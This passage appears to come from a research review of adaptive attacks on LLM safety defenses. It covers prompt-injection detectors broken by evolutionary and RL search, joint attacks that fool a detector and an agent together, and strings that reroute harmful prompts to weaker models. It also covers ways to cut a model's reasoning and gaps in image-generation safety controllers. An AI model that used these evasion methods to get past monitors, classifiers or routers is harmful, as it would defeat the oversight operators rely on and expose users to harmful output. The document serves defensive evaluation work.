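Three of the defenses only changed the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with delimiters, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but attacks found by evolutionary search succeeded 95% of the time or more. The third, RPO, adds a prompt optimized against known jailbreaks. Attacks found by reinforcement learning succeeded against it 98% of the time.

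Training the model to resist attacks did no better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside data, had a reported attack success rate of 2%, which the team raised to 96%. StruQ, which has a similar aim, failed in every case the team tried. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to produce nonsense when it starts on something harmful, failed 100% of the time. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites another team that also reached 100% against Circuit Breakers by making three changes to the attack used in the original evaluation. As with adversarial training on images, training on examples collected in advance does not protect a model from attacks optimized against the finished version.

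Four of the twelve defenses were separate classifiers that screen text for injections, so they most closely resemble a controller's risk estimator. The attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time against three (Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful injections looked like routine office notes, so a detector that saw them out of context could not have flagged them without also flagging many harmless messages.

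The last two defenses relied on something the attacker was not supposed to know. Data Sentinel has a model repeat a secret key while reading the suspect text, and treats failure as a sign of injection. The original paper reported almost no missed attacks, but reinforcement learning found text that let the model repeat the key and still redirected the main model, which then performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy. MELON runs the agent a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the same tool call appears in both runs. Evolutionary search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how MELON worked. With that information, it found text that made the agent act differently in the two runs, and success rose to 95%.

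These headline figures come from different models, and the choice of model affects them greatly. The table gives the AgentDojo results for two of the four models the team used.

| Defense | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
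| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The static attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, so testing only that way would have given any defense a perfect score. The starting figure of 1% for Spotlighting is also partly due to the model, since Spotlighting was paired with MetaSecAlign. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely changed the static result.

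The row with no defense is the right baseline for the adaptive columns, and most defenses improve on it only slightly. On Gemini, PIGuard made the largest difference, but the agent completed about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. A detector tuned to let more harmless work through might lose some of its resistance to attacks.

### People and algorithms

Human competitors beat every challenge in the study by Nasr and colleagues. The team compared them with evolutionary search on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. Search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios within 800 queries, while at least one person succeeded in each of the 29.

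That comparison favors the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario independently, while the search ran once, without restarts. The result can fairly be read as a large crowd beating one automated run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly ahead of the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

The security company Gray Swan then organized a larger competition with several AI developers and government institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report its results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded against all of them, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt. Participants varied widely in skill, and a few strong ones had a disproportionate effect on the results, so the average success rate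 is a poor guide to what an expert could do.

Human attackers no longer lead in at least one setting. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe *GPT-Red*, a model that OpenAI trained to write prompt injections by having it compete against defenders that were also learning. On scenarios from the Gray Swan competition, it found more working attacks than the human participants had. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6, but Wallace and colleagues still call robustness "far from solved".

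By late 2026, attacks carried over from the human competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such low rates meant the problem was solved. The attacker, built at Google DeepMind, was a swarm of sixteen agents in eight teams that shared notes and their best candidates, with a total of 320 attempts per scenario. When three weaker Gemini models each ran such a swarm against Gemini 4 Argon, none succeeded in the first 150 attempts, so a test using only those attackers would have made Argon look fully resistant. When Argon itself ran the swarm, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% with the full budget.

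This experiment provides only limited evidence about products. The swarm tried to make the agent take random harmless actions, which may arouse less suspicion than harmful ones, and Google had switched off the defenses that normally surround its models.

### Joint attacks and repeated attempts

Before Nasr and colleagues' work, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had already bypassed eight defenses for agents this way, using white-box attacks, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They built agents on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, and ran 100 test cases. Without any defense, ordinary injections succeeded 56% of the time on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent. The defenses mostly lowered those rates, in one case from 56% to 12%. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defense, on each agent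 the team tested it on.

Three of the eight defenses were detectors, and against two of these the researchers used a joint attack, which aims to fool the detector and control the agent at once. It searches for a string that minimizes

*L* = *α* × *L*(attack) + (1 − *α*) × *L*(detect).

The attack term falls as the agent becomes more likely to take the attacker's action, and the detection term falls as the detector becomes more likely to call the text harmless. The weight *α* sets the balance between them. When the two models divided text into different tokens, Zhan and colleagues alternated between steps for each goal. A fine-tuned detector had caught 61% of the original injections. After the joint attack, it caught 1% of those aimed at the Vicuna agent and 10% of those aimed at the Llama agent. An attacker with less access could not compute the gradients directly, and the models tested were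 far weaker than current ones. But the result shows that a second model adds little protection if the attacker can optimize against both.

Attackers can adapt without white-box access. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) presents a benchmark in which one language model attacks another for up to fifteen rounds. The attacker remembers earlier attempts and responses, but the defender starts afresh each round. Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) played both roles in 21 scenarios, for a total of 945 contests. In the first round alone, attacks succeeded 0%, 0% and 1% of the time against the three defenders. By round fifteen, the success rates had reached 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% and were still rising. The conference abstract gives a slightly higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%.

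More attempts would help any attacker, even one that didn't learn from them. To separate the effect of learning from that of extra attempts, Jain and colleagues gave some attackers the same fifteen attempts but no memory. On three scenarios, attackers with memory won 13 of 36 contests and those without it won none. The sample is small, but the difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

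The team also saved the inputs from 62 successful contests and replayed them. The inputs worked again in 67% of trials on the same model but in only 12% on a different model, so testers who collect attacks on one model and reuse them on another are running a much weaker test than the original attackers did. A defense can also help in one scenario and not in another. Adding one paragraph that told the defender to trust its original task over later additions cut successful attacks from 13 of 45 to none in a scenario with forged instructions, but left them at 18 of 45 in a scenario about leaking a password.

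### When the judge is wrong

AgentDojo measures success with a program that checks what the agent did, which leaves little room for opinion. Jailbreak studies usually use another model to judge whether the answer was harmful, and that model can wrongly label an answer as harmful or harmless.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with human majority votes on 596 answers. Three general-purpose models were usually right when they called an answer harmful, but they recognized only 6% to 65% of the answers that people considered harmful. Wrapping a harmful answer in benign framing changed these judges' verdicts 57% to 100% of the time. A defense tested with such a judge can look strong because the judge misses the defense's failures.

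The opposite error makes attacks look too strong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that one automated judge had marked as harmful, and people rated only 1,437 of them harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance on a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers, and averaging their scores did not help. The study deliberately focused on disputed cases and left out the plain refusals that any judge would recognize, so its result does not mean that judges perform at chance in general.

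The judge's errors distort comparisons between attacks. The Best-of-N attack tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request, and each variation is another chance for the judge to mislabel a harmless response as harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision (the share of its "harmful" verdicts that people confirmed).

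Rando and colleagues also note that if a safety controller filters answers with a model similar to the judge, the two will tend to miss the same attacks. A defense that used the judge itself as the filter would get a perfect score by construction.

Nasr and colleagues saw an attacker exploit the scoring in their experiments. The attacker could choose both the prompt and the phrase it had to make the model produce, and it chose a repeated string that language models tend to copy anyway. The higher score was therefore not evidence about the defense. The team says it checked all its attacks by hand for this kind of error, which makes its jailbreak results more credible than automated scoring alone would.

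### How far the results reach

One objection is that the attackers had more computing power and feedback than real attackers would. Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether a defense works, not how much trouble it causes attackers, and that a defense that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary processors is not secure in the way that encryption is. Their data also weaken the objection about computing power, because where evolutionary search succeeded, it needed a median of between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the defense and the model.

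The complaint about feedback is harder to dismiss, because the search received the detectors' confidence scores, which a product would not normally reveal. An attacker who plants an instruction on a web page may never learn how an agent responded to it. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their competition, where participants saw the agent's conversation before writing the attack. They describe their results as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single injection, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. Still, an attacker can often practice on a personal account with the same product, so low success in real use may reflect how few attackers have done so.

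Nasr and colleagues concede that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defenses, because they followed each original paper's test and varied the attack. The figures of 71% and 94% are therefore not good evidence that PIGuard is a better product than PromptGuard, particularly given PIGuard's effect on ordinary tasks.

They also accept that detectors can stop unsophisticated attackers. Their competition gives some support for this, but not for every defense. MELON reduced the share of successful submissions against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%. But submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 43.7% of the time with Spotlighting and 28.8% without it. Each defense faced only one task, and participants divided their effort as they liked, so the second result does not show that Spotlighting does harm, but it does mean that protection against casual attackers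 needs its own evidence.

The size of the reversals also varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best static and the best adaptive attack on a set of defenses for a small model, Qwen3-4B. Average attack success rose from 21.7% with the static attack to 41.8% with the adaptive one. On a Llama model, the gap was only 11.5 percentage points. The paper's adaptive attacks may have been weaker, or its static ones stronger. Either way, readers cannot estimate adaptive attack success by adding a standard correction to a static result.

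Nasr and colleagues did not test defenses such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any outside material, because the attack could not succeed in most of their scenarios. They point out that such designs suit a limited range of tasks and make agents less useful. Since the study omits these designs, it does not show that every defense fails. The results do support the conclusion that when a defense relies on a model to recognize or ignore hostile text, success against static attacks is poor evidence that it will withstand an adaptive one.

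### Defenses that may have held in 2026

Papers on several newer defenses report good results under adaptive attack, but the defenses' own designers usually ran the tests. *WARD* (2026), a guard model for agents that browse the web, resisted both an attack its designers built and an attack from another team's software. *MINE* (2026), which removes suspicious passages from documents, faced an attacker who knew its algorithm and settings and planted text in two places to get past its filter. The paper calls it the only usable defense under that attack. But a single attack leaves many others untried, and the designers who devise it, though they know the defense best, also have the most reason to want it to succeed.

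*RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method for agents, is more cautious. It reports running another team's adaptive attack. For most combinations of model and defense, the attack never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from. The paper states that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limits its claims to static attacks.

The more promising results come from checks outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements for keeping secrets, using an attacker that evolved its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every arrangement that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. Ordinary program code that checked each response before it reached the user leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Looking for a particular secret is a much narrower task than recognizing harmful advice,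 so the result does not apply to most of what a safety controller has to estimate.

For agents, an outside check can compare each proposed action with a written policy. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out an adaptive test for action-level defenses, including CaMeL and the open-source system Progent. The attacker knows the policy and optimizes against the deployed monitor. The paper argues that if attack success stayed near zero, that would be evidence that such defenses are meaningfully stronger than earlier ones. According to the paper, nobody yet knew in June 2026 whether they would withstand such an attacker.

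## Why a safety controller is itself a target

Most of the defenses that failed in these tests tried to recognize or resist hostile input themselves. A safety controller instead sets how much protection other components apply. An attacker who misleads it has not yet obtained anything harmful, so the argument for treating controllers as targets has several steps.

### The argument in four premises

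1. The controller computes its decision from input that the attacker influences.
2. That decision changes how much protection the system applies.
3. An attacker can shift such a computation by optimizing the input.
4. The input that shifts the decision can still produce the harmful result.

If all four hold for a system, at least one input produces a harmful result under less protection than the designer intended. This does not establish how long an attacker would need to find that input, how often it would work, or whether the system would be safer without its controller.

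Attackers can influence what nearly every safety controller in use reads. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the automated checks on that model review everything it reads, including memory, not just the latest message. This helps catch requests hidden in a document or spread over a conversation, but it also means that anyone who writes any of that material can affect the score. Some signals are harder to influence. Anthropic also considers account trust signals, and the extra checks that OpenAI runs on some GPT-5.6 requests depend partly on how many risky requests an account has made recently. A controller that used only a customer's verified identity would avoid reading material an attacker could write, but it could not tell that customer's dangerous requests from the harmless ones.

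The second premise is true by definition, although the form of protection varies. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a controller that changes which model answers. When a classifier flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, the system sends the request to Opus 5, which has less knowledge of biology and is therefore less useful to a malicious user.

The third premise is based on the long record of attacks on learned classifiers and detectors. That record does not prove the premise, and it does not extend to every kind of check. For example, code that looks for one particular secret in an answer has no learned boundary for an attacker to exploit.

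The fourth premise is the contested one. Suppose a controller applies lighter protection whenever its risk score *s*(*x*) falls below a threshold *τ*. Let *A* be the set of inputs with *s*(*x*) < *τ*, and *B* the set of inputs that produce the harmful result under the lighter protection. An input in *A* is easy to find, because any harmless question is in *A*, but the attacker needs one that is also in *B*. The words that lower the score may also confuse the model or dilute the request until the answer is useless, and the model's own training may still lead it to refuse. Zhan and colleagues found such inputs for two detectors using a joint attack, but they had white-box access and the models were small.

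### Control-plane integrity

The clearest tests of the third premise come from routers, which save money by sending easy questions to a cheap language model and hard ones to an expensive model. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) studied routers in *Rerouting LLM Routers*. They call any system that coordinates several models in this way a control plane, a term borrowed from computer networking. Control-plane integrity means that hostile input cannot subvert the decisions about which model or check handles a request.

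A router with two models follows the rule

*R*(*x*) = *M*(weak)(*x*) if *S*(*x*) < *τ*, and *M*(strong)(*x*) otherwise,

where *S*(*x*) is an estimate of how much the query *x* needs the stronger model. The operator tests the router on typical queries and sets *τ* to keep costs down, for instance so that at most half the traffic reaches the strong model. An attack on integrity makes the system break that policy.

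This attack changes which model handles a request, whereas an ordinary adversarial example changes the model's answer. The attacker may even want the answer left alone. For example, a customer of a cheap service could use the attack to get the expensive model's normal answer to every question. Shafran and colleagues note that the two kinds of attack could be combined. If a system sends content to different models that each specialize in one kind of harm, steering a request away from the right specialist could help it escape detection. They left testing this to future work.

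The attack searched for a short string of nonsense that raised the router's score, then placed the same string in front of every query. Plain instructions to treat the query as complex worked poorly. The tests covered four open-source routers on open-ended questions, multiple-choice questions and school arithmetic, with each threshold set to send about half the queries to the strong model. When the attacker knew the router's parameters, the string redirected between 73% and 100% of the queries that would have gone to the weak model, and at least 90% in ten of the twelve combinations of router and benchmark. No query moved from the strong model to the weak one. Finding a string on one graphics processor took an average of 6 to 31 minutes, depending on the router. Strings found on one router also worked on others, but less consistently. On the multiple-choice questions, they redirected between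 16% and 82% of the queries that would have gone to the weak model.

The attack did not noticeably lower answer quality. Scores on the open-ended questions stayed at about 8.3 out of 10, and accuracy on the multiple-choice questions changed by between −1 and +5 percentage points. Accuracy in arithmetic rose from 44–50% to 63–67%, because the stronger model was much better at it. Sometimes a model remarked on the odd text but still answered the question. Shafran and colleagues suggest that language models tolerate noisy input but the routers do not. This gives the fourth premise some support, since text that misleads a small estimator need not disrupt the large model behind it. However, the questions were harmless, so the attack did not have to overcome any refusals.

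The team then tried the same 40 strings on commercial routers, whose workings they did not know, using 72 questions. The results varied widely:

- **Unify** sent 49% of the original questions to the strong model. The strings redirected 79% to 91% of the rest, depending on which open-source router they came from, and raised the cost by a factor of about 1.7.
- **NotDiamond** already sent 82% to the strong model, and the strings redirected only 15% to 21% of the rest.
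- **OpenRouter** sent 96% to a cheaper Llama model. Nine of the 40 strings moved all of these to GPT-4o, which raised the cost more than eightfold, and the others had no effect.

These tests date from late 2024, so they are poor evidence of how the products behave now. But they show that an attacker can sometimes mislead a router without querying it first.

Because the strings were gibberish, a filter for unnatural text caught 97% of the altered queries with one router, while wrongly flagging 3% of normal ones. Shafran and colleagues then required their search to find strings that looked about as natural as ordinary queries. At the same threshold, the filter caught none of the queries altered with the new string they examined. Across the routers and benchmarks, the more natural strings still redirected between 51% and 100% of the weak model's queries.

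### Routing harmful prompts to a weaker model

*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined safety by testing the same four open-source routers against three attacks. The white-box attack used gradients, the gray-box attack used the router's scores, and the third used a language model to write suitable text without any information about the router. The paper reports an average attack success rate above 80%.

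That average is a poor guide to safety. It matches the success rate of attacks meant to raise costs, which averages about 80% across nine results on school arithmetic. Attacks that pushed queries toward the weaker model had lower success rates, mostly below 60%. For harmful prompts, the nine results average only 33%.

The harmful prompts were 50 questions, each asked directly and in four jailbroken versions. The stronger model, GPT-4o, gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the prompts, and the weaker one, Mixtral, to 76%. In the table, "redirected" means the share of prompts originally routed to GPT-4o that the attack sent to Mixtral.

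| Router | Attack | Redirected | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | Gray-box | 92.4% | 42.8% | 73.4% |
| Matrix factorization | No knowledge | 62.6% | 42.8% | 63.7% |
| Similarity ranking | Gray-box | 44.8% | 45.2% | 58.9% |
| Similarity ranking | No knowledge | 10.2% | 45.2% | 46.7% |
| BERT classifier | Gray-box | 23.4% | 45.2% | 52.4% |
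| BERT classifier | No knowledge | 13.5% | 45.2% | 47.3% |
| Language model | Gray-box | 8.7% | 40.4% | 39.5% |
| Language model | No knowledge | 35.8% | 40.4% | 50.8% |
| Language model | White-box | 5.5% | 40.4% | 39.0% |

One router failed almost completely, while another sent slightly more of the harmful prompts to the safer model under two of the three attacks. Zhang and colleagues explain a similar result on harmless questions by saying that extra text, especially rare words, makes a query look more complex, which hinders an attacker who wants it sent to the weaker model.

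The top row is also relevant to the fourth premise. After the attack, 96.2% of the prompts went to Mixtral. If the added text had no effect on the answers, the expected share of harmful answers would be 0.962 × 76% + 0.038 × 10.4%, or about 73.5%, and the measured share was 73.4%. This suggests that the text changed which model answered without making that model less likely to give a harmful answer. However, the results would look the same if the team had scored answers to the prompts without the added text, so directly comparing answers with and without it would give stronger evidence.

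Attackers may already have exploited this weakness in a product. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the security company Adversa AI that adding a short phrase to a harmful request could make GPT-5's router send it to a faster, less secure model.

Their proposed defense, also called RerouteGuard, is another classifier. It compares each new query with four known normal ones and blocks the query if most of the comparisons suggest tampering. It was almost perfect against the original attacks. Because it is one more learned component that reads the attacker's text, it also needs to be tested against adaptive attacks. Its designers did this by adding the guard's output to the objective of two of the attacks. The gray-box version never succeeded, while the white-box version succeeded 26% to 32% of the time, compared with 86% to 99% without the guard.

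The guard therefore resists the attacks its designers tried. The zero result is less convincing than it looks, because it came from one search method with one fixed balance between fooling the router and fooling the guard. The designers also trained the guard on simple questions with text added to push them toward the stronger model, so its success against that attack does not show that it would stop harmful prompts from being routed to the weaker one.

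Routing also happens inside single models. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. *RouteHijack* (2026) presents an attack that shifts this routing away from the experts most involved in refusing. The attack worked well on models with highly specialized experts, because it could avoid the safety experts without making the model incoherent. In models with fewer experts, safety and general language ability were more entangled, so bypassing safety was more likely to damage language ability. The fourth premise may therefore be weaker for systems in which the parts that provide safety also do the ordinary work.

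### Schedules

An attacker can also influence a scheduler's decisions about time and quantity. *Jumping the Line* (Dai, Shahout and Sharif, 2026) describes an attack on a scheduler unrelated to safety. Services that run language models for many users can reduce the average wait by handling short jobs first, but they don't know in advance how long an answer will be. A system called TRAIL estimates the length with a probe on the model's activations, the same kind of component that Cunningham and colleagues put at the front of their safety cascade.

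With white-box access, Dai and colleagues found suffixes that cut the predicted length of answers by up to 83.4%. The altered requests moved forward in the queue and finished up to 1.53 times as fast on average, while other users' requests moved back. Part of the speedup came from somewhat shorter answers, but predicted lengths fell much more than actual lengths.

Unlike the router attacks, this attack often reduced answer quality. A language model compared the answers to one set of instructions with reference answers. Llama-3-8B's answers won 84% of these comparisons before the attack and 23% after it, even though their average length barely changed. Mistral-7B's win rate fell only from 89% to 74%. On multiple-choice questions, three of the four models lost less than four percentage points. Suffixes that lowered the prediction by a smaller amount reduced quality even further.

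One possible reason for the difference is that the routers were separate from the models that answered, whereas TRAIL's probe reads the internal state of the model that writes the answer. Text that shifts such a probe has to change that state, which may also change the answer. If so, estimators that read activations would be harder to fool without spoiling the attack. However, one study of length predictions is not enough to establish this, and the result for Mistral shows that the damage can be modest.

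Dai and colleagues also tried making the scheduler less sensitive to its estimates. Rounding predictions up to multiples of 128 tokens reduced the attacker's speedup from 1.42 to 1.25. Treating every prediction below 120 tokens as 120 reduced it from 1.43 to 1.20, but the attack then delayed 59% of other users' requests, up from 37%. Making a scheduler rely less on its estimates reduces what an attacker can gain, but also makes the estimates somewhat less useful for scheduling.

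Reasoning models raise a similar problem that is more closely tied to safety. They work through a question before answering and vary how much computation they spend on it. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a study of OpenAI's o1 models, found that more computation often made attacks less successful. Forty people attacked o1-preview at five levels of computation without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three levels in between.

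This gives attackers a reason to make the model think less, and the study's human testers found a prompt that did so. Combined with a prompt full of examples of the wanted behavior, it was considerably more effective against o1-mini than against o1-preview. However, a monitor can easily notice an unusually small amount of computation. Most of the other attacks in the study succeeded without reducing the model's computation.

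The benefit of extra computation also depends on the model it is added to. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation did little for a vision-language model with only light adversarial training when the attack on the image was strong. It helped noticeably once the researchers reduced how much the attack could change the image.

More computation can even make a model easier to jailbreak. Looped language models pass their internal state through the same layers several times and can produce an answer after any pass. *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested two sizes of one such model, Ouro, after each of four passes. The table gives the average success rate of three jailbreak methods.

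| Model | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes | 4 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B, as released | 29.9% | 48.9% | 61.8% | 61.1% |
| Ouro-1.4B, after preference training | 19.2% | 2.7% | 26.9% | 35.4% |
| Ouro-2.6B, as released | 48.1% | 70.2% | 72.9% | 71.5% |
| Ouro-2.6B, after preference training | 33.5% | 47.0% | 61.6% | 37.6% |

Preference training teaches a model to favor the better of two answers. After this training, the smaller model was fairly safe with two passes and far less safe with four, so testing it with one number of passes would reveal little about its safety with others. Wang and colleagues set the number of passes, so their results do not show that an attacker could control it. But looped models can adjust the number of passes to the input, and a scheduler that did so for this model could shift the attack success rate between 2.7% and 35.4%.

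### How controllers fail

An attacker can exploit four kinds of failure, which can also occur together.

| Failure | What happens | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Risk underestimated | The score stays below the threshold, or is too low to trigger a strong correction | A stronger check never runs, or the intervention is too weak |
| Wrong route | The request reaches a model or check unsuited to it | An answer from a less safe model, or from a more capable one than intended |
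| Protection ended too early | The scheduler stops checking or correcting while harm is still possible | The harmful part appears after protection has stopped |
| False alarm | The controller reacts to harmless input | Wasted computation, slower service or blocked users |

Which route is unsafe depends on the design. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the weaker model was the riskier destination because it refused less often. With Fable 5, the weaker model is the safe destination, so an attacker would try to stay with the stronger one. Ending protection too early is a particular concern for controllers that steer image generation, since many of them reduce their corrections in later steps.

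An attacker can cause false alarms without any harmful output, which makes the fourth premise easier to satisfy. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes attacks that make a safeguard reject a victim's legitimate requests. As *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the attacker adds text to a template that the victim's software uses for every prompt. The victim unknowingly submits this text with each request, which the safeguard then blocks. The attacker first needs access to the template, and the victim can end the attack by finding and deleting the text.

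In some designs, false alarms can affect more than the requests that triggered them. If an account sends many requests that look risky, OpenAI may temporarily run its additional checks on every request from that account to the two larger GPT-5.6 models, including requests unrelated to biology or cybersecurity. This hinders persistent attackers. In principle, an attacker could also slow down a victim's other work by planting suspicious text in material the victim's agent reads, though no published test shows that this is practical.

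False alarms are common even without an attacker. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some of their test prompts or sent them to the less capable Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. Anthropic acknowledges false positives and says it is working to reduce them. Raising the threshold would reduce them but also make underestimates more likely.

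### The return-to-baseline objection

A defender of controllers can reply that fooling one achieves little, because the underlying safeguard is still there. At worst, the attacker leaves the system as it would have been without a controller.

If the underlying safeguard runs in full on every request and the controller can only add protection, never make an answer more harmful, an attacker who fools the controller must still defeat the safeguard. Any single input that would fail against the safeguard alone also fails against the combination. *Decoupled Safety Control*, which adds corrections on top of older image safeguards, comes close to this arrangement. If an attacker neutralized its controller, the attack success rate could rise from 8.9% back to the older method's 48.1%, leaving users no worse off than before the controller was added. But anyone who had released the model because of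 the 8.9% figure would have accepted a much larger risk than they thought.

The objection fails when the controller has replaced something stricter. By Zhang and colleagues' figures, a service that sent all their harmful prompts to GPT-4o would have given harmful answers to 10.4%. Adding the matrix-factorization router, which sent half of the prompts to Mixtral to save money, raised that to 42.8% before any attack, and the gray-box attack raised it to 73.4%. The attack did not return the system to its earlier state, because the designer had removed the earlier protection from half the traffic when installing the router. The same can happen in a cascade if a full check used to examine every request and now examines only those that a lighter check selects.

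A developer may also use a controller instead of withholding a capability. Anthropic says it launched Fable 5 with these safeguards so that general users could have the vast majority of the model's capabilities. If an attacker gets past the biology classifier, the only remaining safeguard is Fable 5's own training to refuse, and Fable 5 knows more biology than Opus 5. Whether this is a return to the baseline depends on what Anthropic would have done without the classifier. If it would have released Fable 5 anyway, the classifier can only help. If it would have offered the public only Opus 5, an attacker who gets past the classifier reaches a more capable model than that stricter policy would have allowed. The controller may still be worth having, given how many people benefit from the better model, but its designers cannot justify it by the underlying safeguard alone.

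A controller can also leave a system worse off by reacting visibly. OpenAI tells users when a request needs additional safety checks, and the answer may take longer to arrive. Anthropic also makes its fallbacks visible, and blocks some requests with no fallback. Honest users need this information to know why an answer was late or which model wrote it. But attackers can also use it to learn whether the controller reacted, separately from whether the model refused. They can then work on getting past the controller and the model's refusals one at a time. Without these signals, they would learn less about why an attempt failed.

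It is unclear how much this helps an attacker. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on harmful prompts, three of the four routers were more vulnerable to attackers who saw their exact scores than to attackers with no knowledge, but the fourth was less vulnerable. A notice that a check has run gives an attacker much less information than a score. OpenAI's account-level checks also make repeated probing harder. An attacker could respond by spreading the attempts over many accounts, and Shafran and colleagues note that this limits any defense that tracks individual users.

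## Controllers that steer diffusion models during generation

A safety controller for image generation can check and adjust the unfinished image at every step. Researchers have published many such controllers and tested most of them on Stable Diffusion, a family of image models whose weights anyone can download.

### Pushing away from an unsafe concept

Let *ε*(*z*) be the network's noise prediction for the current picture *z* without a prompt, and *ε*(*z*, *p*) its prediction with the prompt *p*. Ordinary guidance multiplies the difference between them by a scale *s*. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) adds a third prediction, *ε*(*z*, *c*), where *c* is a fixed text that describes unsafe content. The software then uses

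*ε*(*z*) + *s* × [*ε*(*z*, *p*) − *ε*(*z*) − *μ* × (*ε*(*z*, *c*) − *ε*(*z*))].

The term with *μ* pushes the picture away from the unsafe concept. The software sets *μ* separately for each number in its internal representation of the picture, by the rule

*μ* = min(1, |*k* × *d*|) if *d* < *λ*, and *μ* = 0 otherwise, where *d* = *ε*(*z*, *p*) − *ε*(*z*, *c*).

Here *k* is a safety scale and *λ* is a threshold. The method is meant to push the image away from the unsafe description only when that description and the user's prompt lead to nearly the same prediction. In controller terms, *d* is the risk score, *λ* acts as a gate, and *μ* is the strength of the intervention.

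Yu and Moon point out that the formula does not quite do this. If *k* is 10 and *λ* is 0.05, a difference of 0.01 gives a push of 0.1, a difference of 0.04 gives 0.4, and a difference of 0.06 gives none. When there is a push, it is weakest where the prompt most resembles the unsafe concept. A difference of −0.5 gives the full push of 1, even though the two predictions are far apart. The cap of 1 also limits the push against a very unsafe prompt.

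These flaws matter even when nobody is attacking the rule. Yu and Moon found that strong settings spread the push to parts of the picture unrelated to the unsafe concept, sometimes producing a different picture that was just as unsafe. They also tested the method on MMA-Diffusion, a set of adversarial prompts that avoid explicit wording. The share of unsafe images was 67.3% without protection and 41.9% at the method's maximum setting.

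### What each controller estimates and adjusts

Later controllers use other signals and act at other points. *SAFREE* (2024) removes the parts of the prompt's numerical encoding that lie close to a set of unsafe concepts. Yu and Moon's SP-Guard scores how strongly the prompt influences the picture during the first ten steps. *SafeCtrl* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) searches the unfinished picture for unsafe regions. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) classifies the prompt before generation starts and edits it if it looks unsafe.

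| Controller | What it estimates | When | What it adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion | How far the prompt's prediction is from an unsafe concept's | Every step | The strength of a push away from the concept |
| SAFREE | How close the prompt is to unsafe concepts | Once, from the prompt | The prompt's numerical form and the model's attention to it |
| SP-Guard | How closely the prompt's pull aligns with unsafe concepts | First ten steps | The strength and location of a push in later steps |
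| SafeCtrl | Which regions of the picture look unsafe | Every step | The prompt's influence within those regions |
| SafeGuider | Whether the prompt as a whole is unsafe | Before the first step | Which words of the prompt remain |

SP-Guard fixes its score after ten steps, applies no safety push until then, and treats a negative score as zero. These rules imply that if the pull of an attacker's prompt did not align with any listed concept during those ten steps, the picture would get no safety push at all, whatever appeared in it later. Yu and Moon do not report whether anyone can write such a prompt for an unsafe picture. It may be difficult, because the prompt has most of its influence in the early steps.

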